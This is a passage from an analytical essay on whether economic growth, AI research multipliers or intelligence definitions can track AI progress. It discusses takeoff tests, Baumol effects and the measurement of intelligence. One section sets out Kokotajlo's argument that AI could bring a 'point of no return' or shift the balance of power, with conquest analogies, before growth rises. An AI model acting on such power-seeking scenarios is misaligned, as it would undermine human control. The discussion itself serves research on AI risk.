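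An economy can fail this test even if AI improves smoothly. The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that when AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, it can grow very quickly for years without much effect on total output. A reply in the discussion, apparently from Christiano, gives a simple model in which AI replaces human work perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output rises by the same factor every year. The table also assumes that human output grows by 3% a year.

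| Yearly increase in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 100) | Increase in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff, by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 97 | 2.2 times | Slow |
| 4 times | 49 | 1.7 times | Fast |
| 10 times | 12 | 1.3 times | Fast |

The dividing line is where AI output grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year. In the bottom row, AI output rises tenfold every year, but total output grows by only about a quarter in the four years before the year in which it doubles, and half of that quarter is ordinary human growth. Anyone watching GDP would have very little warning of the doubling.

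The reply raises its author's estimate of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. It also puts the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10%, so most of the increase comes from cases near the dividing line. The model leaves out the extra output that people and AI can produce by working together. Including it would make growth rise earlier and the takeoff look slower, though another participant thinks the effect is small enough to ignore. The reply adds that the same events could pass or fail the test depending on how AI research is valued relative to other work when measuring output.

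### Kokotajlo's case against growth

In 2020 Kokotajlo argued that growth is a poor guide to the events that matter most for people worried about AI. His argument has four steps:

1. Faster growth would be an effect of better AI. Nothing else, such as fusion power or space mining, is likely to speed up the world economy noticeably within twenty years.
2. People trying to reduce the risks of AI should care most about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to do so. If AI brings that about, it too will be an effect of better AI.
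3. The abilities that cause a point of no return may differ from those that raise growth, and may come first.
4. The two effects may also take different lengths of time to follow from the abilities behind them.

He concludes that growth and the point of no return are only loosely connected, and that there is a good chance the point of no return will come years before growth speeds up.

The third step depends largely on price. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Hardly any employer would pay that to replace an office worker, so GDP would barely move. But a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a brilliant strategist. New abilities tend to appear first in expensive systems, and AI has to be cheaper than people before it can take over a large share of ordinary work. A government could also keep its best AI secret, and the AI would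 then shift the balance of power without adding much to output.

For the fourth step, he compares the time it takes to build factories with the time it takes to seize power. Companies have to design and test products, build production lines and compete with established firms, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. If AI research moves quickly while companies do this work, much better systems may exist by the time the first useful ones have spread. Growth might then go from 3% to 300% a year without a period at 30% in between.

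Kokotajlo's main historical evidence is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but estimated world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. World growth did not pick up much until around 1850. The comparison is suggestive, but world output is an average, which could have barely changed while the conquering countries grew quickly. Britain's population, for example, was already growing much faster in 1700 than in the Middle Ages. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

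The argument works well against using growth as an alarm. Anyone who wants to wait for 10% growth before acting needs a reason to think that the dangerous abilities will come later, and Kokotajlo gives several plausible ways they could come sooner, though he accepts that they could also come later. The argument is weaker against Cotra's definition, because her assumption of widespread use removes deployment delays and the effects of secrecy. Price is still a problem, because a system that costs $10,000 an hour may not be profitable to use in most jobs.

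Davidson reached a similar conclusion while building a model that predicts growth. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he considered measuring the speed of AI's arrival by how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. He noted that this would be easy to measure, but AI abilities might grow explosively with little or very delayed effect on GDP. He instead chose to measure the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

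### Growth as a public test

The best reply to Kokotajlo is that growth is useful for checking claims about AI, even if it gives poor warning. National statistics offices calculate GDP from a huge number of transactions, and AI companies play no part in this. A company can train its model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, or rate its own model's contribution to its research. But it can't make the world economy grow by 10% without selling people a great deal that they want.

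Economic theory gives some reason to expect very capable AI to pass such a test. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models in which AI lets machines replace labour, and so reproduce themselves, and models in which AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas. They find that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both, and that both effects raise growth.

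The growth rate is simple to calculate if robots can do every job, including building robots. Let $A$ be the number of robots that one robot can build in a year, and $s$ the share of their work that people devote to building more. The number of robots, and therefore output, grows at the rate $s \times A$. If each robot can build one copy of itself a year and people devote a fifth of the work to this, the economy grows by 20% a year without any new inventions. Trammell (2026) observes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that some octopuses can multiply by 250,000 in a year, so physics allows machines to reproduce far faster than one copy a year.

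A public test like this gives much stronger evidence when AI passes it than when AI fails it. If the world economy grew by 30% a year for a decade, it would be very hard to argue that AI had changed little. But a decade of 3% growth could mean that AI was weak, expensive, tightly regulated or slow to spread. It could also mean that AI had changed production enormously in ways GDP did not reflect.

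### What GDP leaves out

Statisticians can't simply add up everything an economy makes, because a tonne of steel and a haircut have no common unit. They instead calculate how fast the quantity of each good is growing and take an average, weighting each good by its share of total spending:

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the growth in the quantity of good $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is its share of spending. If people spend 20% of their money on a good, a 1% increase in its quantity adds 0.2% to GDP. Trammell gives the formula for consumption, but the same principle applies to GDP as a whole.

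A free good has no share of spending, so it adds nothing directly to measured GDP. If a student stops paying a tutor $40 an hour and learns as much from a free chatbot, measured GDP falls. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people were asked how much money they would want for giving up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was much greater than the revenue of the companies that provide the chatbots.

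Statisticians could correct for this. A project called GDP-B uses surveys of the same kind to value new and free goods, and Trammell thinks perfect survey answers would solve this problem in principle. He thinks the more serious difficulty comes from the spending shares, which change as the economy changes.

#### A sector that becomes 1,000 times more productive

When AI makes something very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their money on it, so its weight in GDP falls. Whatever remains slow and costly takes up a larger share. This is called Baumol's effect, after the economist William Baumol.

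Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Half of them write software, half care for the elderly, and people spend half their money on each. AI then makes every software worker 1,000 times as productive but leaves care workers' productivity unchanged. The effect on total output depends on how willing people are to replace care with software, which the elasticity of substitution measures.

| Elasticity of substitution | Software's share of spending afterwards | Increase in total output | Average growth if the change takes ten years |
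|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0 times | 7% a year |
| 0.5 | 3% | 3.8 times | 14% a year |
| 1 | 50% | 32 times | 41% a year |

With an elasticity of 0, people want software and care in fixed proportions. Nearly all the software workers move into care, and the economy produces about twice as much of both. Output can't more than double, because there are only 100 workers and care takes as much labour as before. The first tenfold gain in software productivity raises output by 82%, and the remaining hundredfold gain adds only another 10%, so growth would be slowest when the technology was most advanced.

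The AI is the same in every row, and growth differs only because of what people want to buy. The AI would miss Nadella's benchmark in the top row, pass it in the middle row, and reach Davidson's explosive growth only in the bottom row.

Measured growth in the same economy also depends on how outputs are weighted. In the bottom row, software output rises 1,000-fold and care stays the same. Total output rises about 500-fold at the prices from before the change, but only doubles at the prices from after it, when software is almost free. Statisticians avoid choosing between the two by updating the weights regularly and linking the results together, which gives the figure of 32.

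Economists who study automation think low elasticities are realistic. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, automation speeds up growth, but very slowly, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1. Even after machines take over most tasks, the tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", hold back total output.

#### New goods after full automation

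Baumol's effect holds back growth only if there is something that AI can't do cheaply. Trammell argues that new kinds of goods could still hold growth back even if AI and robots eventually did everything.

In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend more and more of their money on music. Economic growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though everyone has as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music as well. Banning string quartets would raise growth again but make people worse off.

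In another of Trammell's models, the output of each good accelerates until it becomes infinite, but the economic growth rate never changes. By the time a good is free and unlimited, people have shifted all their spending to goods that are still scarce. He compares this with books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

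He accepts that real GDP is useful for many ordinary comparisons. In any given year, people in countries with a higher GDP almost always live better, and within one country, later and richer decades are usually better than earlier and poorer ones. But he argues that GDP is not much help in comparing possible futures, because the better of two paths that technology might take by 2046 could easily be the one with slower growth.

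Trammell still takes explosive growth seriously. If AI automated everything, his central guess, based on the octopus comparison, is a peak growth rate about a million to ten million times today's. But he gives a quarter of the probability to a peak of no more than ten times today's rate. He also sees a chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as beaches, government or the human touch, will limit growth permanently before it rises more than tenfold. The overall chance that growth never gets past ten times its current rate is then

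$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The numbers are personal judgments. Trammell expects AI to bring what is probably the largest economic transformation in history, but he sees only about an even chance that growth will ever exceed the rate in Cotra's definition.

### Faster AI research in a slow economy

GDP could also grow slowly because AI improves mainly at work that matters for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad capability, which raises economic output.

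Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research, so this feedback loop needs no help from AI's ability to run a warehouse or advise a patient. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, including the effect of the loop. As in their simpler model, research keeps speeding up by itself if

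$$\varepsilon > 1$$

Broad capability has to meet a different condition. Let the pass-through be the percentage gain in broad capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient, and let $s$ be the percentage change in the pass-through itself for each 1% gain in efficiency. Broad capability keeps speeding up only if

$$\varepsilon + s > 1$$

If the pass-through is constant, $s$ is 0 and both kinds of capability accelerate together. But the pass-through may be shrinking, which would make $s$ negative. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if AI surpasses people at optimising algorithms but lacks the data to surpass them at practical work.

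Suppose, for example, that $\varepsilon$ is 1.2 and $s$ is −0.3. These invented values satisfy the condition for research but not the one for broad capability. By the time algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient, their efficiency is growing about 4 times as fast as it was originally ($1{,}000^{0.2}$). The pass-through has fallen to about an eighth of its original value ($1{,}000^{-0.3}$), so broad capability is growing at about half its original rate. An economist would therefore see AI's contribution to growth fading even though an observer at the AI company would see research moving four times as fast.

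Cunningham and colleagues admit that dividing capabilities cleanly into narrow and broad is a strong simplification. Narrow progress would probably reach all work whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and software, and some of that work has economic value. It could also spread suddenly to other work if, for example, an AI built to do well on benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. They still think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate soon.

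If they are right, a very high AI R&D progress multiplier could coexist with ordinary economic growth, and an observer who knew only one of these figures would badly misjudge the other.

### From AI use to output

So far, AI's gains seem to shrink between individual tasks and the whole economy. In software development, for example, where people use AI heavily, Demirer and co-authors (2026) find that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it may not have sped up as much as coding. The number of releases also doesn't measure their value, because a minor update counts the same as a product that millions of people adopt.

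Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the following three years, which is about 0.27 percentage points of extra output growth a year. Raising growth from 3% to Nadella's 10% would take seven extra points a year, about 26 times as much.

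The survey is weak evidence about the latest systems, since much of the three-year period came before coding agents were widely used. Executives may also be poor judges of gradual change, and they can't report on firms that don't exist yet. But their answers are consistent with the broader account by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small relative to its measured capabilities.

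Adoption figures do little to explain the gap, because a firm counts as an adopter whether its staff use AI to redesign the business or to shorten emails. Cunningham and colleagues want data that links AI use on particular tasks to the output of the firm or industry, measured repeatedly as the models improve. Such data could help separate two explanations for weak growth. If firms are only slow to reorganise, output should keep rising even with existing models, but if AI's abilities are too narrow, output should level off until broader models arrive.

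The speed of adoption can matter as much as the AI's ability. Davidson's report puts world GDP at about $100 trillion, roughly half of which goes to workers, so AI that automated 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year, or 10% of world output. This would raise the level of output, not permanently change its growth rate. Spread over five years, the increase would lift growth from 3% to about 5%. If firms somehow adopted the AI fully in one year, growth would reach about 13% and then fall back. The same AI would therefore meet Nadella's benchmark if adoption took one year, but not if it took five.

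AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than the economy, roughly tripling each year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That is close to the dividing line of 3.2 in the simple version of Christiano's test. But revenue is a poor proxy for the AI output in that model, because it leaves out most of what users gain, and today's AI mostly works alongside people instead of replacing them. Revenue would also have to keep growing at this rate for many years before AI companies earned as much as everyone else combined.

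### Growth from building data centres

AI also raises GDP before anyone uses it, because GDP includes investment. When a company builds a data centre, the construction work and the locally made equipment count as output in the year they are produced, even if the company never switches the machines on.

Suppose a country with a GDP of $20 trillion raises its yearly spending on data centres from $200 billion to $400 billion. The extra $200 billion is 1% of GDP. If half of it pays for imported chips, statisticians subtract that half because the chips were produced abroad, so the extra spending adds 0.5 percentage points to growth. If spending stays at $400 billion the next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth, although the country is building as much as before. If spending falls back to $200 billion, it lowers growth by about 0.5 percentage points.

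AI's effect on its users appears elsewhere in the accounts. If AI helps a hospital treat more patients with the same staff and buildings, the hospital's productivity rises and stays higher after data-centre construction stops. To separate this effect from that of building data centres, an economist could subtract data-centre investment, net of imports, from total growth and then check whether the rest of the economy is producing more from its labour and capital. The second step is harder because productivity figures rely on real GDP and so share its problems with free goods and shifting weights.

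A construction boom is mostly evidence of what investors expect from AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, not current revenue. The money also buys computing power for training and running later models, so construction may lead to better AI and eventually to more output. But construction can slow for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

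## Whether measures of effect are measures of intelligence

Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody ever runs an AI model in it, and no one would call that growth a measure of intelligence. A similar objection applies to all the outcome measures. It can be put as a short argument:

1. A measure of intelligence should not change when only a system's resources change.
2. Research speed, discovery rates and economic growth do change when only resources change.
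3. Therefore, none of them measures intelligence.

Resources here include chips, time, copies of the AI, data, laboratories and money. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise seems true, because in the earlier example a company that lost nine-tenths of its chips also lost nine-tenths of its speed-up, even though its AI had not changed. The first premise depends on what intelligence is, and the best-known definitions conflict.

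### Four definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends observations and rewards, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

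Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 4 and 10 bits. A chess program that earned the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. A simple learner that earned half the reward in each of the other two would score about 0.16. Legg and Hutter rank a very basic learning program above the chess computer Deep Blue for the same reason.

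Only the agent's choices affect this score. The environment waits for each move, so an agent that thinks for a century does as well as one that makes the same choices in a second. Copies help only if they choose better as a group than one would alone. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, or even calculate the score exactly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simple ones more weight.

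In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, measured "optimisation power" by how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a system achieves. Reaching the best thousandth of outcomes takes about 10 bits, and reaching the best millionth takes about 20. He proposed thinking of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, across many kinds of problem.

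François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence", because developers can reach any level of it by adding built-in knowledge or training data. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises his measure as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the learning required.

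Chollet also adjusts for how far a task departs from the examples the system learned from. He calls this the generalisation difficulty:

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{solution} \mid \text{training solution})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

The difficulty is a ratio of two program lengths. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns the simplest perfect answer to the training examples into a solution to the task. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If the conversion takes 300 bits and the solution takes 1,000, the difficulty is 0.3. If the training answer already works in new situations, the difficulty is 0.

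In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

| Definition | Does speed count? | Do extra copies count? | Is there an upper bound? |
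|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No, only the choices | Only if the group chooses better | Yes, AIXI's score |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, if time is one of the resources | They lower the score unless results rise in proportion | Yes for optimisation power if outcomes are finite; the ratio can rise as costs fall |
| Chollet | Not computing speed, only learning from little experience | No | Yes for skill at each task; he later claimed one for intelligence too |
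| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | He gives no score, so none |

In 2019 Chollet saw no reason to assume that humans were as efficient as possible. In March 2026, according to the economics blog Noahpinion, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He thought even clever people had not quite reached the limit, however.

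### Whether resources are part of intelligence

Bostrom's definitions contradict the first premise, since under them enough speed or enough copies can make a system superintelligent. Chollet's definition supports it, at least for knowledge and training data. Other researchers make limited resources part of the definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Pei Wang's view that intelligence is the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists one that refers to making the best use of limited resources, including time. On these definitions, giving a system more resources doesn't make it more intelligent, because intelligence is the ability to manage with limited ones.

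Legg and Hutter reject resource limits in a definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". Yet they write that solving a problem in the very long run might take little intelligence, because one could try a vast number of solutions. Their framework handles this only in part. An agent that tries solutions in the world uses up turns and may miss rewards, but the framework does not penalize an agent for trying them internally. A program that searches further ahead because it has more chips can therefore score higher.

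The premise also assumes that we can tell a system apart from its resources, which is hard even with animals. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If the extra tissue is a resource, we should ignore it when comparing the two species, which seems absurd. Chollet has to draw a similar line, treating a system's built-in learning strategies as intelligence and its built-in knowledge as outside help, but he admits that the distinction is partly subjective. For example, the mechanism people use to navigate could be either.

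For an AI company, the answer depends on whether "the AI" means the file containing the trained model or everything the company runs. Adding chips changes the whole system but not the file, though the model's answers may improve if the extra chips let it think for longer.

The first premise is also too strict, because a measurement can depend on circumstances and still be useful. Athletics officials still time sprinters even though a tailwind makes them faster, but they record the wind and don't accept a 100-metre record if the tailwind was above two metres per second. A more reasonable premise would be that results can rank two systems by intelligence only if the systems had the same resources. The argument then has the weaker conclusion that multipliers and growth rates from different companies or years cannot be read directly as a ranking of their AI.

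### What the multiplier holds fixed

The second premise is clearly true of discovery rates and economic growth, neither of which holds anything fixed. It is less clearly true of the AI R&D progress multiplier, because Kokotajlo and Lifland define it using the same hypothetical laboratory for every company, both with and without AI. A company therefore can't raise its multiplier at a given date by buying chips.

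But the limit changes, because the hypothetical computing power grows each year. The same AI could have a higher multiplier in 2030 than in 2027 just because the standard laboratory had become larger. The figures companies publish come from their own laboratories, with their own chips.

The number of copies a laboratory can run depends on the model's efficiency as well as on computing power. Suppose engineers find a way to run a model with a tenth of the computing power without changing any of its answers. The standard laboratory can now run ten times as many copies on the same chips, so the multiplier will probably rise. The AI has become more intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition, because it gets the same results with fewer resources, but not by Chollet's, because it needs as much experience as before to learn a new skill.

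Another objection is that intelligent systems obtain resources for themselves. If an AI earned the money for its company's new chips, it seems unfair to subtract the chips' effect from its achievements. This is a good reason not to assume that every resource was given to the AI, but it doesn't help us compare an AI that earned its chips with one that started with them. A person who inherits a fortune and a person who makes one may have the same bank balance, and we would need to know their histories to learn anything about their abilities.

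Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher by comparing its skill at research tasks with people's, "not overall productivity including compute bottlenecks". The multiplier is their estimate of what such skill would accomplish in a particular laboratory, and they don't claim that it measures intelligence.

### Four cases

If a company runs ten times as many copies of the same model on ten times as many chips, each copy gives the same answers as before, but the company's research speeds up, so an outcome measure rises. Chollet's measure doesn't. Legg and Hutter's rises only if the copies work as one agent and make better choices together, and Yudkowsky's falls unless the results improve tenfold. For Bostrom, the company has moved closer to collective superintelligence. Anyone who thinks of intelligence as a property of the trained model has to attribute the rise in the outcome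 measure to something other than greater intelligence.

Now compare a million average researchers with one outstanding one, as in Tadepalli's example of first-year students and Alec Radford. A simple calculation shows when the crowd would do better. If each average researcher has a probability $p$ of finding a crucial idea independently, the chance that at least one of $N$ researchers finds it is

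$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If an average researcher's chance $p$ of finding an idea is one in a million, a million of them working independently have a 63% chance of finding it, which is better than an outstanding researcher whose chance is 50%. But if the idea is beyond every average researcher, $p$ is 0 and no number of them is enough.

The crowd also has to recognise the right idea. In mathematics a computer can check a million proposed proofs, but nobody can quickly check a million research plans, and average researchers might pick the wrong one. The crowd's success therefore depends on the type of problem as well as the number of researchers. Even if the crowd and the outstanding researcher had the same multiplier, perhaps only one of them could solve the next problem.

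Tadepalli's own model only partly avoids this difficulty. For a task that AI can do, the model equates an AI that does outstanding work with one that does adequate work cheaply. He acknowledges that his criticism still applies there, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for all of research.

The crowd could itself be considered an intelligent system. Chollet notes that companies, markets and science fit many accepted definitions of intelligence, and thinks the main reason people don't call them intelligent is that they aren't human-like enough. He also accepts that people become somewhat more general problem-solvers when they work together. If the crowd counts as intelligent, its results may be evidence of how intelligent it is, but they still provide little evidence about the intelligence of any member.

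The third case is a brilliant mind with no laboratory. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug, and only 50 come back for a check-up, of whom 30 have recovered. The recovery rate is 30% if none of the missing patients recovered and 80% if all of them did. Without further data or assumptions, reasoning alone cannot narrow that range, so a superintelligent doctor who knew nothing else would have to give the same answer as a competent student. Outcome measures would rate the two equally, but Legg and Hutter's score would rate the doctor higher because it also covers environments in which the better mind could run experiments.

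Luck can also make results a poor guide to intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Saying "yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, so an intelligent player will say "yes" again in the thirteenth. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in that round. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Over many different games, the more intelligent player would do better. But economic growth comes from only one run of history, so nobody can average out the luck.

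Finally, some problems have a best possible result that more intelligence can't improve. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. Chollet accordingly treats the highest possible skill as a property of the task, not of the player. Legg and Hutter describe an even more extreme case, in which an environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment could be very complex and still be completely easy. Intelligence may still affect how fast a player reaches the maximum. If one AI played noughts and crosses perfectly after five games and another after five thousand, their final results would be the same, but Chollet's measure would capture the difference.

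### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei has a general way of describing these cases. Economists ask how much output rises with a little more labour, land or capital, and he thinks they should ask the same about intelligence. He compares it to pilots in an air force. More pilots help until every plane has one, and then hardly help at all. If $E$ is the effect on some task and $q$ is the ability of the AI, the marginal return to intelligence is the slope

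$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial q}$$

with everything else held fixed.

Amodei lists five things that can reduce how much effect additional intelligence has. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and people's reluctance to change can delay even good ideas. Physical laws limit what anyone can do.

This table uses invented numbers to show how much the slope can differ between tasks. Each doubling of ability halves the forecaster's error and doubles the researcher's rate of success.

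| Ability | Noughts and crosses (share of games not lost) | Forecast of a chaotic system (days ahead) | Useful results per 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 100% | 3.6 | 20 |
| 8 | 100% | 3.9 | 40 |

In the forecasting column, errors grow tenfold every day, and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches a fixed size. Starting with an error ten times smaller therefore adds only one day of useful forecasting, and halving it adds 0.3 days. The same eightfold difference in ability raises the three results by 0%, 30% and 700%. Someone who saw only the results couldn't work out the difference in ability without knowing these slopes. Depending on how steep the slope is, the results can hide a large difference between systems or exaggerate a small one.

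The returns to intelligence also change with time. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many obstacles eventually, for example by designing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Returns that look small when measured over one year could therefore look large over ten.

He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He thinks this will probably happen but have less effect than one might imagine, because other things will limit what AI can achieve even as it keeps getting smarter. In a later interview, quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that in some areas a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. If he is right, outcome measures could level off while AI continued to improve.

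The optimality bound Chollet mentions would also make effects level off, but because there may be little room for intelligence itself to improve. On Amodei's view, a much more intelligent system may exist and still have few ways to use its advantage. An outcome measure alone could not distinguish these explanations.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Noahpinion, think many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that trained people are already close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting elections, which would be a good test but is so far only a prediction. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, gives a reason to doubt this. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of language with little success, and then language models learned to use language fluently. Other phenomena that seem random may also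 have patterns too complex for people to grasp.

Smith also argues that AI could transform the economy without being much smarter than people. A refinery could record everything its workers and machines do, and AI could search the recordings for small improvements that nobody had written down. This would require fast processing of huge amounts of data more than exceptional reasoning. Rapid growth would then be evidence that AI was useful and plentiful, but not that it was extraordinarily intelligent.

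### Adjusting for resources

The simplest fix is to give each model the same chips, staff, data and time, and compare what it achieves. This requires access to the models and agreement on a budget, and the choice of budget can reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that soon learns to earn a reward of 0.9 every turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning only 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns, the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at about turn 640, and after 1,000 turns it leads by about 936 to 900. A comparison therefore has to cover several budgets, and its ranking holds only within the range tested.

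Another approach is to divide the effect by the resources used, as Yudkowsky does with optimisation power. This works if doubling the resources doubles the effect, but the effect usually grows more slowly. Consider a program that tries random designs and keeps the best. With 1,000 tries, its result is typically in about the top thousandth of designs, which is about 10 bits of optimisation power. With a million tries, it reaches about 20 bits. The program is the same, but its optimisation power per try has fallen by a factor of 500. Dividing by resources can therefore turn a measure that rises with resources into one that falls with them, which also fails the first premise.

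A better method is to fix the result and compare the resources each system needs to reach it. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research taste this way: someone with ten times better taste needs a tenth of the experimental resources for the same algorithmic progress. Chollet similarly thinks that reaching a sufficient level of skill with few resources is usually a more useful goal than reaching the maximum with unlimited resources. But this comparison gives no finite number if the weaker system can't reach the target with any amount of resources. Whoever makes the comparison also has to decide whether to count the resources used to train the AI, which are spent once, or only those used to run it.

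A company could instead swap in a weaker model, leave the rest of its laboratory unchanged and measure how much research slows, much as in the trial described earlier. The main difficulty is deciding what "unchanged" means, because weaker models are often cheaper to run. The numbers below are again invented.

| Model | Copies | Chips used to run them | Progress per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
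| Weaker, same number of copies | 1,000 | 250 | 2.0 |
| Weaker, same number of chips | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

The stronger model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the weaker one does if the number of copies is the same, but only 1.15 times as fast if the number of chips is the same. The first ratio is a better guide to the quality of each copy's work, and the second is closer to what the company would lose if it had to use the weaker model. In a laboratory where a shortage of experiments already limits how much extra AI work speeds up research, both ratios could be close to 1 even if one model was much more capable. The trial would also have to last long enough for staff to adjust, because habits formed around the stronger model would put the weaker one at a disadvantage.

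The remaining option is to publish several numbers without combining them. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three kinds of data: how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances. If progress doubled in a year when experiment compute also doubled, readers with these figures would at least know not to credit the whole increase to better AI.

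Several numbers won't always give a ranking, because one system may learn faster while another does more with the same chips. Combining them into a single score requires weights, which are open to dispute. Chollet calls his weighting of tasks subjective, and Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments has met the objection described above. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that such learning is one sign of intelligence. Separate figures are less convenient, but they let readers choose the comparison that fits their question.

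### When only the effect matters

For safety and policy, it may be enough to measure AI's effects, without knowing how intelligent the systems are. Suppose two companies each compress five years of AI progress into one, the first with a few brilliant AI researchers and the second with millions of ordinary ones. Governments would have one year to prepare for the results in either case. An outcome measure that gives both companies the same score is therefore correct for this purpose, and adjusting the score for the number of chips would be a mistake.

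The source of the effect also matters when a government decides what to do. Restricting the second company's supply of chips would directly limit how many researchers it could run. The first company might be harder to slow down, because its researchers could get more from each experiment. Thieves who copied the first company's model could also make fast progress with few chips, but they would need a very large data centre to get similar results with the second's.

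Measures of effect also miss abilities that nobody is using yet. A model that could design dangerous experiments might have no measurable impact until someone connected it to a laboratory. Its impact could then jump in a day without any change to the model. A safety team would need to test the model's abilities beforehand, with the tools and computing power it might later have.
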